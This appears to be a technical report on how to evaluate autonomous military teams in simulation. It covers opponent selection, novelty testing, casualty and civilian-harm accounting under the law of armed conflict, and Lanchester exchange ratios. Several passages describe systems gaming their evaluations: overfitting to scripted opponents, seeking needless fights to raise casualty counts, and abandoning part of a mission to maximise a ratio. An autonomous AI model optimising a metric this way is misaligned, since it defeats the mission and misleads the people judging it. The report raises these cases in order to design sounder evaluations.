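A team can also learn to beat a scripted opponent without learning the task, so testing it only against that opponent can greatly overstate its ability. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a player trained only against a standard opponent with one trained partly by self-play, in which software practises against copies of itself. The first player beat the standard opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 but lost to the self-play player by 14.3 to 0.7.

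*MARPO* (2025) attributes the same problem in teams to SMAC's narrow range of opponents. A newer version, SMAC-HARD, switches at random between several opponent scripts. *SLICR* (2026) extends it with opponent teams trained by other software, and separates the opponents available in training from those used only in the test. Held-out opponents are as important as held-out scenarios, and a report is hard to trust if it doesn't list the opponents the team trained against.

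### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known military evidence on choosing opponents comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, sponsored by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Eight organisations entered software for simulated one-against-one air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a series of increasingly advanced opponents for the trials. The simplest flew straight and level at a fixed speed and did not react to the other aircraft. The next made small changes of height and speed on a timer. A third used scripted responses matched to the state of the fight, and the most advanced had learned by self-play.

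A ladder like this helps evaluators see where a competitor starts to struggle. However, the laboratory gave competitors its opponents beforehand to train against, so scores against those opponents partly reflect performance on training material. The three-day final was a better test because competitors also had to face each other and a human pilot.

Heron Systems won the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, as Johns Hopkins APL announced. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that their software, the runner-up, lost to Heron's but also beat a highly trained F-16 pilot 5–0. The identical scores against a human pilot did not show which program would win when the two fought each other. Five fights is also a small sample, since a program that wins only 55 percent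 of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty.

Before the final, Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of their software in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The table shows wins and losses for three versions; the remaining fights were draws.

| Version | Against their first version | Against a cautious opponent | Against an aggressive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56–18 | 46–45 | 56–39 |
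| 7 | 54–20 | 60–29 | 67–21 |
| 9b | 64–15 | 62–26 | 65–16 |

An evaluator who used only the first opponent would rate versions 2 and 7 about equal. Against the cautious opponent, version 7 won more than twice as often as it lost, while version 2 won only about as often as it lost. Pope and colleagues entered version 9b because it had the best total. This was reasonable, but the best of 13 versions tends to owe some of its score to luck, so the score in the table is probably a little too high.

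These were duels between single aircraft, with exact information about the opponent's position and no sensor noise, so they can't show how an autonomous team would perform in a mission. They do show that a win rate means little unless the opponent is specified, even in a simple, well-controlled contest.

### Human and adaptive opponents

The main reason to use human opponents is that they can notice a pattern and change their approach, but a short match gives them little time to do so. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested software for competitive Pokémon, a two-player strategy game. The software won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But over enough games, strong players learned to beat it. Evaluators who use human opponents should let the same people play repeatedly and report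 whether the team's results decline. This is slow and expensive, and people get tired, so human opponents can cover only a small part of the scenario range.

Software can do a similar job much faster. Evaluators freeze the team's software, then train an opponent solely to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) calls this opponent a best-response agent and notes that training one is easier than training the original software, because the frozen team doesn't adapt. The opponent's success is an estimate of the team's exploitability, or how much an adversary can gain by learning the team's particular weaknesses.

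In the Pokémon study, the researchers trained an opponent against the strongest player from each of four settings. After three million training steps, each opponent won about 100 percent of its games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a player trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all the players trained with one.

A player that practises against copies of itself may still overfit to its latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, according to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A common remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents and practise more often against the difficult ones. *Learning to Contest* (2026) gives some evidence that a pool helps. In its experiments, a group of agents shares a contested resource while a free-rider tries to take more than its share.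 On an exploitability scale where 6 means no protection, groups trained against one fixed free-rider scored between 1.90 and 2.24, while groups trained against a growing pool scored between 1.20 and 1.51.

A crushing defeat by a trained opponent shows that the team has a weakness, which an adversary might find if it had a stolen copy of the software or many encounters to learn from. It doesn't show that the team would lose to the first enemy it met, because the trained opponent has practised against an exact, frozen copy of the team, perhaps millions of times, and few real adversaries could do that. The opponent may also have found a flaw in the simulator that wouldn't exist in reality.

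A good result can also mislead, because training can fail to find the best attack. Measured exploitability is therefore only a lower bound. In the *Learning to Contest* experiments, when competition for the resource was intense, a simple free-rider that always claimed the resource gained more than the trained one did. Evaluators should therefore keep simple scripted opponents in the test even after they have trained more sophisticated ones.

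The trained opponent also needs a goal that matches what the evaluation measures. An opponent rewarded for destroying friendly machines will search for weaknesses that cause losses, but may never discover that it could stop the mission by delaying the team until dusk. An evaluation that counts both losses and mission completion probably needs a separate opponent for each. If it uses several opponents, the report should give the worst result as well as the average, since a real adversary won't choose its methods at random.

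### Unannounced changes

Even held-out scenarios usually vary things that the developers knew might vary. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) studied how software copes with changes it hasn't been told about. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a small simulation called Scenario Zero, in which software controls an aircraft that has to destroy a storage site while avoiding two missile launchers. When the launchers' range was increased, the software didn't detect the change, and it kept sending aircraft and losing them.

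The programme sorts changes into eight levels. The examples here come from Scenario Zero.

| Level | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town, where nobody may fire, appears nearby |
| Agents | A launcher's range increases |
| Actions | A launcher becomes able to move |
| Relations | A sensor stops sending data |
| Interactions | A sensor sends false data |
| Rules | Engagement is lawful only at certain times |
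| Goals | A launcher hunts the aircraft instead of defending the site |
| Events | An enemy aircraft arrives halfway through |

The levels don't rank difficulty, since a false sensor reading could be much harder to handle than a new enemy aircraft. The researchers vary difficulty by making easy, medium and hard versions of the same change.

The test is a series of battles in the same simulation, called a campaign. After a certain number of ordinary battles, the researchers introduce the change without warning. They plan to measure how often the software detects a change correctly, how many battles it needs to do so, and how well it performs afterwards. These measures are much more informative than a single score because they distinguish a team that loses three machines before it adapts from one that never adapts, even if both lose the first battle.

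The scoring for Scenario Zero is less convincing. The software gets 1 point for destroying the target within the time limit without friendly losses, half a point for giving up without losses, and nothing if it loses aircraft or runs out of time. Giving half a point for a sensible retreat is a good idea, since a test that rewards only victory encourages reckless behaviour. But the scheme also treats giving up as proof that the software detected the change, and winning as proof that the software understood the change. Software can give up for a bad reason or win by luck. Evaluators need a separate record of what the software detected, and they need some campaigns with no change so they can count false alarms.

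Chadwick and colleagues also leave out changes that make the mission easier, because they consider them unimportant. But some of these changes, such as the surrender of a launcher's crew, are very important for a team that uses force.

The 2026 work with SMAC-style battles tests part of this in whole teams, by changing the opponent's behaviour or introducing opponents the team hasn't met. It covers a narrower range of surprises than the eight levels. A wider test is harder to sustain because developers can train for a change once they learn about it. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new changes, preferably from people who had no part in building the team.

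## Counting friendly losses and adversary casualties

People choose the probabilities a simulator uses to calculate casualties and the definitions it uses to classify them. Two honest evaluators who choose differently can therefore report very different losses for the same team in the same scenario.

### From a shot to a count

A simulated casualty usually requires one unit to detect another, decide to shoot, hit it and do enough damage. The simulator settles most of these steps by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with a probability. If the chance of a hit is 0.5, any draw below 0.5 is a hit. In an evaluation of an autonomous team, however, the decision to shoot should come from the team's own software, because that is what the evaluators want to test.

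Hauck, Hudson and colleagues, in *Vulnerability/Lethality Simulation Enhancements*, describe how simulators of the 1990s handled the last step for ground vehicles. A look-up table gave the chance of each kind of damage for a particular weapon, target, range, angle and area of hit. There were usually four kinds: the vehicle can't move (a mobility kill), can't shoot (a firepower kill), can do neither, or is a complete loss (a catastrophic kill). One row of such a table might look like this, with invented numbers:

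| Result of a hit | Probability | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Can neither move nor shoot | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Can't move | 0.20 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Can't shoot | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| No effect | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

A draw of 0.37 leaves the vehicle unable to move. On this row, one hit in ten produces a loss if only complete losses count, compared with six in ten if any damage counts.

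Some analysts carry an average forward instead of drawing each outcome at random. Klopcic (1999), in *The Vulnerability/Lethality Taxonomy as a General Analytical Procedure*, warns against this "averaging too soon" because it hides unlikely but serious outcomes. Suppose a team needs at least one of its three relay drones to stay in contact, and each drone has an even chance of being lost. On average 1.5 drones survive, so the team never loses contact in a model that uses the average. If the model instead draws each drone's outcome separately, the team loses all three drones, and so loses contact, in about one run out of eight.

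In live exercises, a referee may decide the result of an engagement. Mann, Fisher and colleagues (2005) note in *An Analysis of Engagement Algorithms for Real-Time Weapons Effects* that referees compensate for crude damage models, especially for indirect fire. A referee can allow for a wall that the model leaves out, but two referees may judge the same hit differently. Evaluators should write the referees' rules beforehand and log every correction next to the original result, so that readers can see how much of a total depends on the corrections.

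### Where the probabilities come from

According to Mann and colleagues, the values in a damage table come from live weapon tests or more detailed models. The tables are often coarse. In one set they examined, a tank was either fully exposed or had only its turret showing, and its speed was either 0 or 5 metres per second. Tables also don't cover every weapon. This is a serious problem for autonomous teams, since small drones and ground robots change quickly and testers may never have fired at the current model. Evaluators should check whether the table describes the machine under evaluation or an older one assumed to be similar.

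The hit and kill probabilities used in a simulation are sometimes partly guesses. In *The Enhanced, Integrated Soldier System on Janus (Army)*, Benchoff, Strother and Tillman (1993) used an army simulation to compare soldiers carrying planned new equipment with an ordinary platoon of 34. They raised the better-equipped soldiers' chances of hitting and killing, based on the project's goals, the existing weapons and "common sense", and found that 13 of these soldiers matched the platoon in a raid. Estimating these values was reasonable for a student project about equipment that didn't exist yet, but much of the advantage the simulation appeared to show came from the researchers' own assumptions. An evaluation that takes a drone's hit rate from its manufacturer has the same weakness.

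Klopcic points out that the traditional mobility and firepower "probabilities" for ground vehicles also include weights for how serious the lost ability is and how likely the vehicle is to need it. A mobility value of 0.4 might therefore describe a vehicle that always loses 40 percent of its usefulness, but a simulator that treats the value as a probability will instead immobilize the vehicle in 40 percent of cases. The weights also depend on someone's judgment of a typical mission, which may be nothing like a team of robots guarding a crossing.

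Analysts disagree about how much this undermines combat models in general. In 2017 the Dupuy Institute wrote that combat models rest on very little empirical knowledge, which it calls the "Base of Sand" problem. Three modellers published a partly critical reply in 2018. The Institute's criticism probably applies more to how people and machines behave under fire than to the damage a familiar weapon does to a familiar vehicle, which testers can measure.

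The software can also misread a correct table. While adapting the damage code of ModSAF, a military simulator, Hauck and colleagues found that the code sometimes looked up the wrong weapon or target. Evaluators can catch such errors by simulating a few hundred single shots and comparing the results with the table by hand.

### How errors reach the totals

The casualty estimate multiplies the probabilities of detecting, shooting, hitting and doing enough damage, so small errors in them compound. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.216, which gives about 11 casualties from 50 opportunities. If each probability is 10 percent too high, the estimate is 46 percent too high.

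Mann and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors in many table entries tend to cancel out, but a systematic error, such as measuring detection rates only on clear days, biases every run in the same direction, so more runs won't remove it.

Errors also affect the rest of the fight, because a unit that is out of action can't shoot. The square-law model used earlier for end conditions shows how much this matters when the sides are closely matched. Suppose 11 friendly units fight 10 adversary units to the finish. Both sides' units are equally good according to the damage table, but the friendly units may actually be worse.

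| True friendly damage rate, as a share of the table's | Friendly losses | Adversary casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6.4 | 10 |
| 90 percent | 7.9 | 10 |
| 80 percent | 11 | 8.2 |

A 20 percent error in one input changes the winner. Evaluators should rerun the scenario with the doubtful probabilities raised and lowered, and report whether the conclusion still holds. Comparing the results with a crewed baseline cancels some of the error if both use the same probability table, but it cancels less if the table is accurate for crewed vehicles and based on guesswork for drones.

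### Defining a loss

A friendly loss is a person or machine on the evaluated side put out of action, and evaluators have to define "out of action" before the first run. If they wait until they have seen the results, they can pick the definition that suits them, perhaps without noticing.

The first choice is whether to count disabled machines as well as destroyed ones. The four traditional kinds of damage suit a tank better than an autonomous team. An unarmed scout drone can't suffer a firepower kill, but it's useless if it loses its camera or radio. Mann and colleagues suggest adding sensor and communication kills. These may be the most important kinds of damage for a team whose members depend on each other's sightings.

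A finer damage scale changes the loss totals. Hauck and colleagues describe a US Army project of 1988 to 1990 that divided a tank's functions into six groups, such as mobility, crew and communications, with several degrees of damage in each. This gave 75,600 possible combinations instead of four kinds of kill. There were fewer complete losses than with the older method, but partial losses rose by more than complete losses fell, and the outcomes of the battles were similar. A second project in 1994 also found fewer catastrophic kills. Units seemed to last longer and fire more ammunition, and the defender seemed to benefit, so the choice of damage scale can favour one side. These results are suggestive at best, because both projects had detailed damage data for only one type of tank and the second team didn't yet recommend adopting the method.

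A count of human casualties can include only the dead or also the wounded. According to Mann and colleagues, the usual tables give the time until a person is incapacitated but not the type or location of the wound. They add that a soldier with a leg wound may still be able to shoot, which matters more in a defence than in an advance. One workable rule is to record every wound, and separately whether the person could still do the assigned job, so that the results show both the harm to people and the effect on the team.

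Vehicle counts can hide human casualties. Hauck and colleagues point out that a mobility kill may mean the driver was hit, although the simulators of the time didn't show this even to the vehicle's crew. An evaluator who counted only vehicles would record the damage but miss the injury, so the log needs a separate entry for each person aboard.

Losses can also be temporary. A drone that lands because of jamming may fly again ten minutes later, and a soldier may return after treatment. Evaluators can set a minimum time out of action for a loss to count, and record when each member left and rejoined the team. In exercises that return destroyed vehicles to play, they also have to decide whether to count the same vehicle as lost twice.

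The record of each loss should also include its cause. A machine that runs out of power and falls into the river is as unavailable to the team as one that an opponent destroyed, so leaving it out would make a team that manages its batteries badly look better than it is. A single-use decoy is harder to classify, but it seems fair to list it as expended if the crewed baseline's expendable equipment is listed the same way.

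### People and machines

If one soldier dies and the team loses one cheap drone, a single column for losses shows two, the same as for two dead soldiers or two lost drones. The table compares several ways of counting losses for two imaginary teams. Team A loses one soldier and one drone, and Team B loses six drones.

| Method | Team A | Team B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single column | 2 | 6 | A |
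| Separate columns | 1 person, 1 machine | 0 people, 6 machines | The reader decides |
| Cost weighting, one soldier equals 4 drones | 5 | 6 | A |
| Cost weighting, one soldier equals 100 drones | 101 | 6 | B |
| Replacement time, with a trained person standing by | 7 | 12 | A |
| Replacement time, including training | 181 | 6 | B |

Reporting friendly losses and adversary casualties in separate columns is the safest choice because it doesn't hide a judgement about what a life is worth. But separate columns don't always show which of two teams ranks higher. The officials who will answer for the decision then have to rank the teams themselves.

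Weighting losses by cost is much easier to defend for machines than for people. If a ground robot costs as much as 30 small drones, counting each as one loss makes little sense. Price is an imperfect weight, because a cheap drone may carry the team's only radio link, and an expensive machine may be one the army has in surplus. Evaluators should therefore publish the plain count of each type next to the weighted total. Extending the weights to people makes the result depend on one contestable number, the weight of a soldier relative to a machine. In the example, Team B looks better if a soldier counts for more than five drones. Few people would set the weight that low, but other comparisons have break-even points where reasonable people would disagree.

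Replacement time measures how long the force has to manage without the lost member. It is useful for judging whether a unit can fight again tomorrow, but the result depends on when the member counts as replaced. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a surveillance team whose members an adversary can compromise. Restoring a ground robot takes 2 units of time and replacing a human analyst takes 5, with other analysts already standing by. The fifth row of the table borrows these figures, which make one soldier equivalent to two and a half drones. Wan and colleagues chose them for a study of compromised members, and they would be a poor guide to combat deaths. The last row instead assumes that training a new soldier takes 180 days and replacing a drone takes one. Neither version measures the loss of the person, so replacement time can only supplement a separate column for people.

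### What counts as an adversary casualty

An adversary casualty is an opposing fighter or unit lawfully put out of action. The category can include the dead, the wounded who can no longer fight, people who surrender, and damaged vehicles or drones. As with friendly losses, people and machines should be counted separately, and the evaluators must specify whether a destroyed vehicle with three people aboard adds one casualty, three or four. The count should come from the simulator's record of each opponent's condition, since the team's reports may be wrong. Armies in real wars have no such record, which is one reason their figures for enemy losses are so uncertain.

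The law of armed conflict prohibits attacking a fighter who has clearly surrendered, has been captured, or is unconscious or too badly hurt to fight back, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets this out, and the basic rule also binds states that haven't joined the protocol. Harming such a person is a violation, so the evaluation must record it in a separate column and not count it as a success or an adversary casualty.

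The legal duty covers people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. The log therefore needs to record both what the person was doing and what the team's sensors could have detected. If a lawyer concludes that nobody could have seen the surrender, the evaluators can note that, but they should still leave the event out of the casualty count, because a team that can't see people surrendering has a serious fault that the evaluation should reveal.

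Many simulations can't record this kind of violation. In some, the opponent has no way to surrender. In others, a unit vanishes when its health reaches zero, so there is no wounded fighter for the team to harm.

The scoring can also discourage a team from taking prisoners. Benchoff and colleagues measured mission time from the first shot until the last enemy was dead and treated a shorter time as better, although their plan for the raid had the platoon leaving with prisoners. By their definition, a raid in which the last two guards surrendered would never finish. If timing instead stops when the last opponent is out of the fight, a team that accepts a surrender gets full credit.

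Evaluators need to be careful with casualty counts even when every casualty is lawful. *On Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, warns that measuring something can change its value. If developers know that the main reported result will be adversary casualties, they have a reason to build a team that seeks out fights its mission doesn't require.

### Civilian harm, friendly fire and unintended engagements

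Friendly fire, harm to bystanders and shots at civilian objects need separate columns because each points to a different failure. A single "errors" column would count a shot that injured a bystander the same as a shot at an empty tractor. Adding these events to the ordinary losses would be worse, because a soldier killed by a teammate would be counted the same as one killed by the enemy.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. A shot at the wrong target therefore counts even if it misses. The term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

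Somebody has to write down the commander's intent before the run in a form that software can check, such as permitted types of target, an area and a time limit, because a simulated commander has no other intentions. Civilians can die in a run that has no unintended engagements, because the definition of an unintended engagement counts collateral damage only beyond an accepted level. Evaluators should therefore count every civilian harmed, and record separately whether the harm stayed within the limits. One event can also appear in two columns of the log. If a drone kills a friendly soldier by mistake, the evaluators record one friendly loss, mark its cause as friendly fire and add one unintended engagement. Adding these entries together would turn one death into two or three.

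For every use of force, the simulator should log what the team took the target to be, what it really was, what the orders allowed, and who or what was harmed. Simulation has an advantage over combat here because the simulator has a record of everyone's true identity. It also has to track status over time, because a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack while doing so and regains it afterwards.

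A count of zero unintended engagements means little without the number of opportunities for harm, because a team that never shoots will also have none. The Department of Defense says that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging a target. Evaluators should therefore report how many civilians and friendly units came within the team's reach and how often it used force. If a team used force 40 times with civilians nearby and harmed none of them, that is evidence of care.

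If a scenario contains no civilians, the simulator will report zero civilian harm whatever the team does, so civilian harm is more accurately recorded as "not tested" than as zero. *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation* (Tolk, 2019) states the general principle that "if we want to evaluate something, it needs to be modeled".

A simulation that includes civilians may still miss harm to them. Mann and colleagues note that damage models usually ignore fragments that miss the target, so in such a model a civilian standing beside the target is safe. Similarly, simulators that don't let units on one side damage each other can't count losses from friendly fire. Before the first run, evaluators can place a civilian and a friendly soldier next to a target, simulate the shot many times, and check that both are sometimes harmed.

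### One run counted in two ways

The next table lists events from an invented run in which a mixed team guards a river crossing. The strict definition counts only people who die and machines that are permanently lost. The broad definition counts any person or machine unable to do their job for at least five minutes. Both definitions are reasonable and count losses from any cause. They apply only to friendly losses and adversary casualties, because the columns for harm and unintended engagements should include every case.

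| Minute | Event | Column | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jamming grounds a drone for six minutes | Friendly machines | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | A hit stops a ground robot, which the army can repair later | Friendly machines | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | Opposing fire wounds a soldier, who can't continue | Friendly people | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | The team stops an opposing vehicle, which its owners can repair later | Adversary machines | 0 | 1 |
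| 18 | The team wounds an opposing fighter, who can no longer fight | Adversary people | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | The team shoots the same fighter again, fatally | Protected persons harmed; unintended engagements | 1 in each | 1 in each |
| 22 | Two opposing fighters surrender | Adversary people | 0 | 2 |
| 26 | A drone mistakes a friendly soldier for an opponent and kills the soldier | Friendly people; friendly fire; unintended engagements | 1 in each | 1 in each |
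| 30 | The team kills an opposing fighter, as its orders allow | Adversary people | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | The same shot injures a civilian, within the accepted limits | Civilians harmed | 1 | 1 |
| 34 | A drone shoots at a farmer's tractor and misses | Unintended engagements | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | A drone runs out of power and sinks in the river | Friendly machines | 1 | 1 |

These are the totals:

| Column | Strict | Broad |
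|---|---|---|
| Friendly people | 1 | 2 |
| Friendly machines | 1 | 3 |
| Adversary people | 1 | 4 |
| Adversary machines | 0 | 1 |
| Civilians harmed | 1 | 1 |
| Protected persons harmed | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly fire | 1 | 1 |
| Unintended engagements | 3 | 3 |

Counting people and machines together gives two friendly losses and one adversary casualty under the strict definition, and five of each under the broad one. The same run therefore looks like a defeat or a draw depending on the definition, and any exchange ratio calculated from these counts changes with it.

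One fighter was lawfully wounded at minute 18 and unlawfully killed by a second shot at minute 19. A simulator that counted only dead opponents would report two adversary casualties and no violation, so the unlawful killing would improve the team's score. Under the broad definition, the fighter became a casualty at minute 18, and the second shot doesn't change the count. The strict definition doesn't count the lawful wound, so the evaluators need an explicit rule to exclude the later death from adversary casualties.

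For most evaluations of autonomous teams, the broad definition is probably the better main count because it includes surrenders, jamming and breakdowns. The strict count is still worth reporting because it shows which losses are permanent. If the simulator logs each event's time, cause and duration, producing both counts takes almost no extra work, and readers can apply a different definition themselves.

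## Turning the counts into exchange ratios

Once evaluators have a count for each side, they usually divide one by the other. The loss exchange ratio is adversary casualties divided by friendly losses. The fractional exchange ratio divides shares of each force instead:

loss exchange ratio = adversary casualties ÷ friendly losses

fractional exchange ratio = (adversary casualties ÷ adversary units at the start) ÷ (friendly losses ÷ friendly units at the start)

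Suppose a run starts with 16 friendly and 17 adversary units, as in TigerClaw. The friendly side loses 8 and the adversary loses 10. The loss exchange ratio is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. The adversary loses 59 percent of its force and the friendly side loses 50 percent, so the fractional exchange ratio is about 1.18.

The two ratios are close here because the forces started at nearly the same size. With unequal forces, one ratio can favor the friendly side while the other favors the adversary. If 10 friendly units fight 20 adversary units, put 13 of them out of action and are then wiped out, the loss exchange ratio is 1.3, which looks like a success. But the fractional exchange ratio is 0.65.

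Hughes (1992) explains in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* that a side with a fractional exchange ratio above 1 will still have units left when its opponent has none. This assumes the exchange continues as it began. Hughes used the ratio to compare fleets of equal total cost. Matching total cost is also a sensible way to compare a large group of cheap drones with a few expensive vehicles, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing machines with people.

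### Stating the formula

A reader can't rely on the name of a ratio. Lauren, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, define the loss exchange ratio as Blue casualties over Red casualties in their introduction, and as Red over Blue when they derive their equation. The abbreviation "FER" is worse. For Hughes it means the fractional exchange ratio, but in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Operational Resiliency Assessment of an Army Company Team* (2015) it means "force exchange ratio", which is the surviving share of the friendly force divided by the surviving share of the enemy force. The same run then has four possible values:

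| Ratio | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exchange ratio | 10 ÷ 8 | 1.25 |
| Loss exchange ratio, inverted | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
| Fractional exchange ratio ("FER") | (10 ÷ 17) ÷ (8 ÷ 16) | 1.18 |
| Force exchange ratio (also "FER") | (8 ÷ 16) ÷ (7 ÷ 17) | 1.21 |

The two versions of FER often differ by much more. If 90 percent of the friendly force and 45 percent of the adversary force survive, the force exchange ratio is 2, but the fractional exchange ratio is 5.5. The Naval Postgraduate School team describes a value of 2 as two-to-one attrition, which its formula doesn't support. Every report should show its formula next to the first ratio.

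### Lanchester's square law

A ratio depends on the scenario as well as the team, and the square law already used for end conditions shows how much. The engineer F. W. Lanchester developed it during the First World War, and it follows from two equations. As before, *F* and *A* are the numbers of friendly and adversary units still fighting. Let *f* be the rate at which one friendly unit puts opponents out of action, and *a* the rate for one adversary unit:

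d*F*/d*t* = −*aA*

d*A*/d*t* = −*fF*

Multiplying the equation for *F* by *fF*, and the equation for *A* by *aA*, makes both right-hand sides equal to −*afAF*. The left-hand sides must therefore be equal too:

*fF* × d*F*/d*t* = *aA* × d*A*/d*t*

Integrating over time shows that *fF*² − *aA*² stays constant throughout the fight. If the friendly side starts with *F*₀ units against the adversary's *A*₀ and wins a fight to the end, it has √(*F*₀² − (*a*/*f*)*A*₀²) units left.

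The next table applies this formula to friendly forces of different sizes, each fighting 10 adversary units of equal quality to the end.

| Friendly units at the start | Friendly losses | Loss exchange ratio | Fractional exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 17.5 |

The units are equally good in every row. A larger force finishes the fight sooner, which gives the opponents less time to shoot. The fractional exchange ratio depends even more on force size than the loss exchange ratio does, so it doesn't correct for an easy scenario.

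A better team can also have a worse ratio. Under the square law, the 10 units that put 13 of their 20 opponents out of action were about three and a half times as good as those opponents, unit for unit. Their loss exchange ratio was 1.3, while a team only as good as its opponents, unit for unit, gets 3.7 if it outnumbers them two to one.

If the law holds, evaluators can remove the effect of numbers. With *F*₁ and *A*₁ units left at the end, the relative quality of the units is:

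*f*/*a* = (*A*₀² − *A*₁²) ÷ (*F*₀² − *F*₁²)

This gives 1 for every row of the table. It is a useful check on a surprisingly good ratio, but only as reliable as the square law.

The dependence on numbers also creates a bad incentive. Slavík and Švígler (2026) prove in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* that, under the square law, putting every unit on one battlefield gives the highest overall ratio. Suppose 24 friendly units must guard two crossings, each against 10 adversary units of equal quality. Sending 12 units to each crossing holds both, with a loss exchange ratio of 1.9. Sending all 24 to one crossing raises the ratio to 4.6 but leaves the other undefended. A team trained to maximise the ratio may therefore abandon half its mission.

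### When numbers matter less

The square law describes aimed fire between forces that can see each other. For dispersed forces that have to search for each other, Slavík and Švígler use a different model, in which losses depend on how often units meet:

d*F*/d*t* = −*aAF*

d*A*/d*t* = −*fFA*

Dividing one equation by the other gives a loss exchange ratio of *f*/*a*, however many units each side has. If 20 friendly units fight 10 equally good opponents, the ratio is 1 in this model and 3.7 under the square law. A scenario writer can therefore change the ratio almost fourfold by changing how easily units find each other, without changing the team.

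Simulations can behave more like the search model even when units aim their fire. Lauren (2005), in *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the MANA Cellular Automaton*, used an earlier version of the software that Gulosh used. In Lauren's simulation, two sides cross a map in opposite directions, each unit avoids other units, and the lines soon break up into clusters. This table treats Blue as the friendly side, so it inverts Lauren's ratios, which have Blue losses in the numerator.

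| Blue against Red | Square law | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 against 100 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 50 against 100 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 80 against 100 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 50 against 100, with Blue's chance of a kill tripled | 1.5 | 2.4 |

In the first three rows, the ratio stays near 1 although Blue's numbers change a lot. It rises sharply when Blue's units become more effective. In this scenario, the ratio reflected the effectiveness of the units fairly well but their numbers poorly, the opposite of what we would expect from the square law.

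Lauren attributes the result to how each side spreads out, and proposes a replacement equation based on that spread. The simulated ratios are more convincing than the equation, whose first version was wrong by a factor of up to 2.9. Lauren and colleagues later adjusted the equation to fit better, but it was still slightly less accurate than the square law in the case with the tripled kill chance. They also found that the square law tends to work better when units stay in one clump.

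### What drones, decoys and long-range fire change

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists the square law's main assumptions: the two sides are exposed to each other, every unit can target its opponents directly, and neither side gets reinforcements. The equations also imply several others, and autonomous teams can violate most of them.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Effect on the ratio |
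|---|---|---|
| Every unit can reach its opponents | Long-range fire | One side may lose units without causing any casualties, however large it is |
| All fire goes at real units | Decoys | Friendly losses fall although no friendly unit fights better |
| Fire is continuous | Missile salvoes and single-use drones | Losses come in jumps |
| Units on one side are alike | Teams of scouts, relays and armed machines | Losing one relay may disable several others |
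| Each unit stays equally effective | Jamming and low batteries | The ratio changes with the length of the run |

The exchange ratio can depend heavily on whether destroyed decoys count as friendly losses. Under the square law, 10 friendly units and 10 equal adversary units wipe each other out, for a ratio of 1. If the friendly side adds 10 decoys that the adversary can't tell from real units and can destroy just as easily, half of the adversary's fire is wasted on decoys. The friendly side then wins, losing only 2.9 real units and 2.9 decoys. The ratio is 3.4 if evaluators count only the real units as losses, and 1.7 if they count the decoys too.

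Hughes models missile combat as salvos rather than continuous fire. The number of units put out of action is the number of accurate missiles that get past the defenders, divided by the number of hits needed per unit. If 4 units fire 3 accurate missiles each at 4 defending units that can stop 3 each, the defenders stop all 12. If a fifth attacking unit joins in, 3 missiles get through, and if one hit is enough, 3 of the 4 defenders are out of action. One extra unit can swing the exchange ratio in such a scenario from very bad to very good, so evaluators should test forces both smaller and larger than the one they care about.

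The model also leaves out range. Hughes notes that a ship is safe if its missiles outrange the enemy's, it can reliably find and track every approaching enemy, and its mission lets it keep its distance. Its loss exchange ratio would be undefined, because its own losses would be zero.

Recent work on drone swarms replaces these equations with simulations of individual machines. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers flying towards a base and defenders flying out to meet them. Each drone fires only at its nearest opponent and is less effective at a distance. In one sample run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers destroyed all the defenders and the base, although the square law predicts a draw. They won because they steered around the defenders, while the defenders didn't avoid them.

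These simulations partly follow the square law. Clark and colleagues found that the number of defenders needed is proportional to the number of attackers and to the attackers' relative rate of fire raised to a power of about 0.6. The square law gives a power of 0.5. With either power, adding drones helps more than raising the rate of fire by the same proportion.

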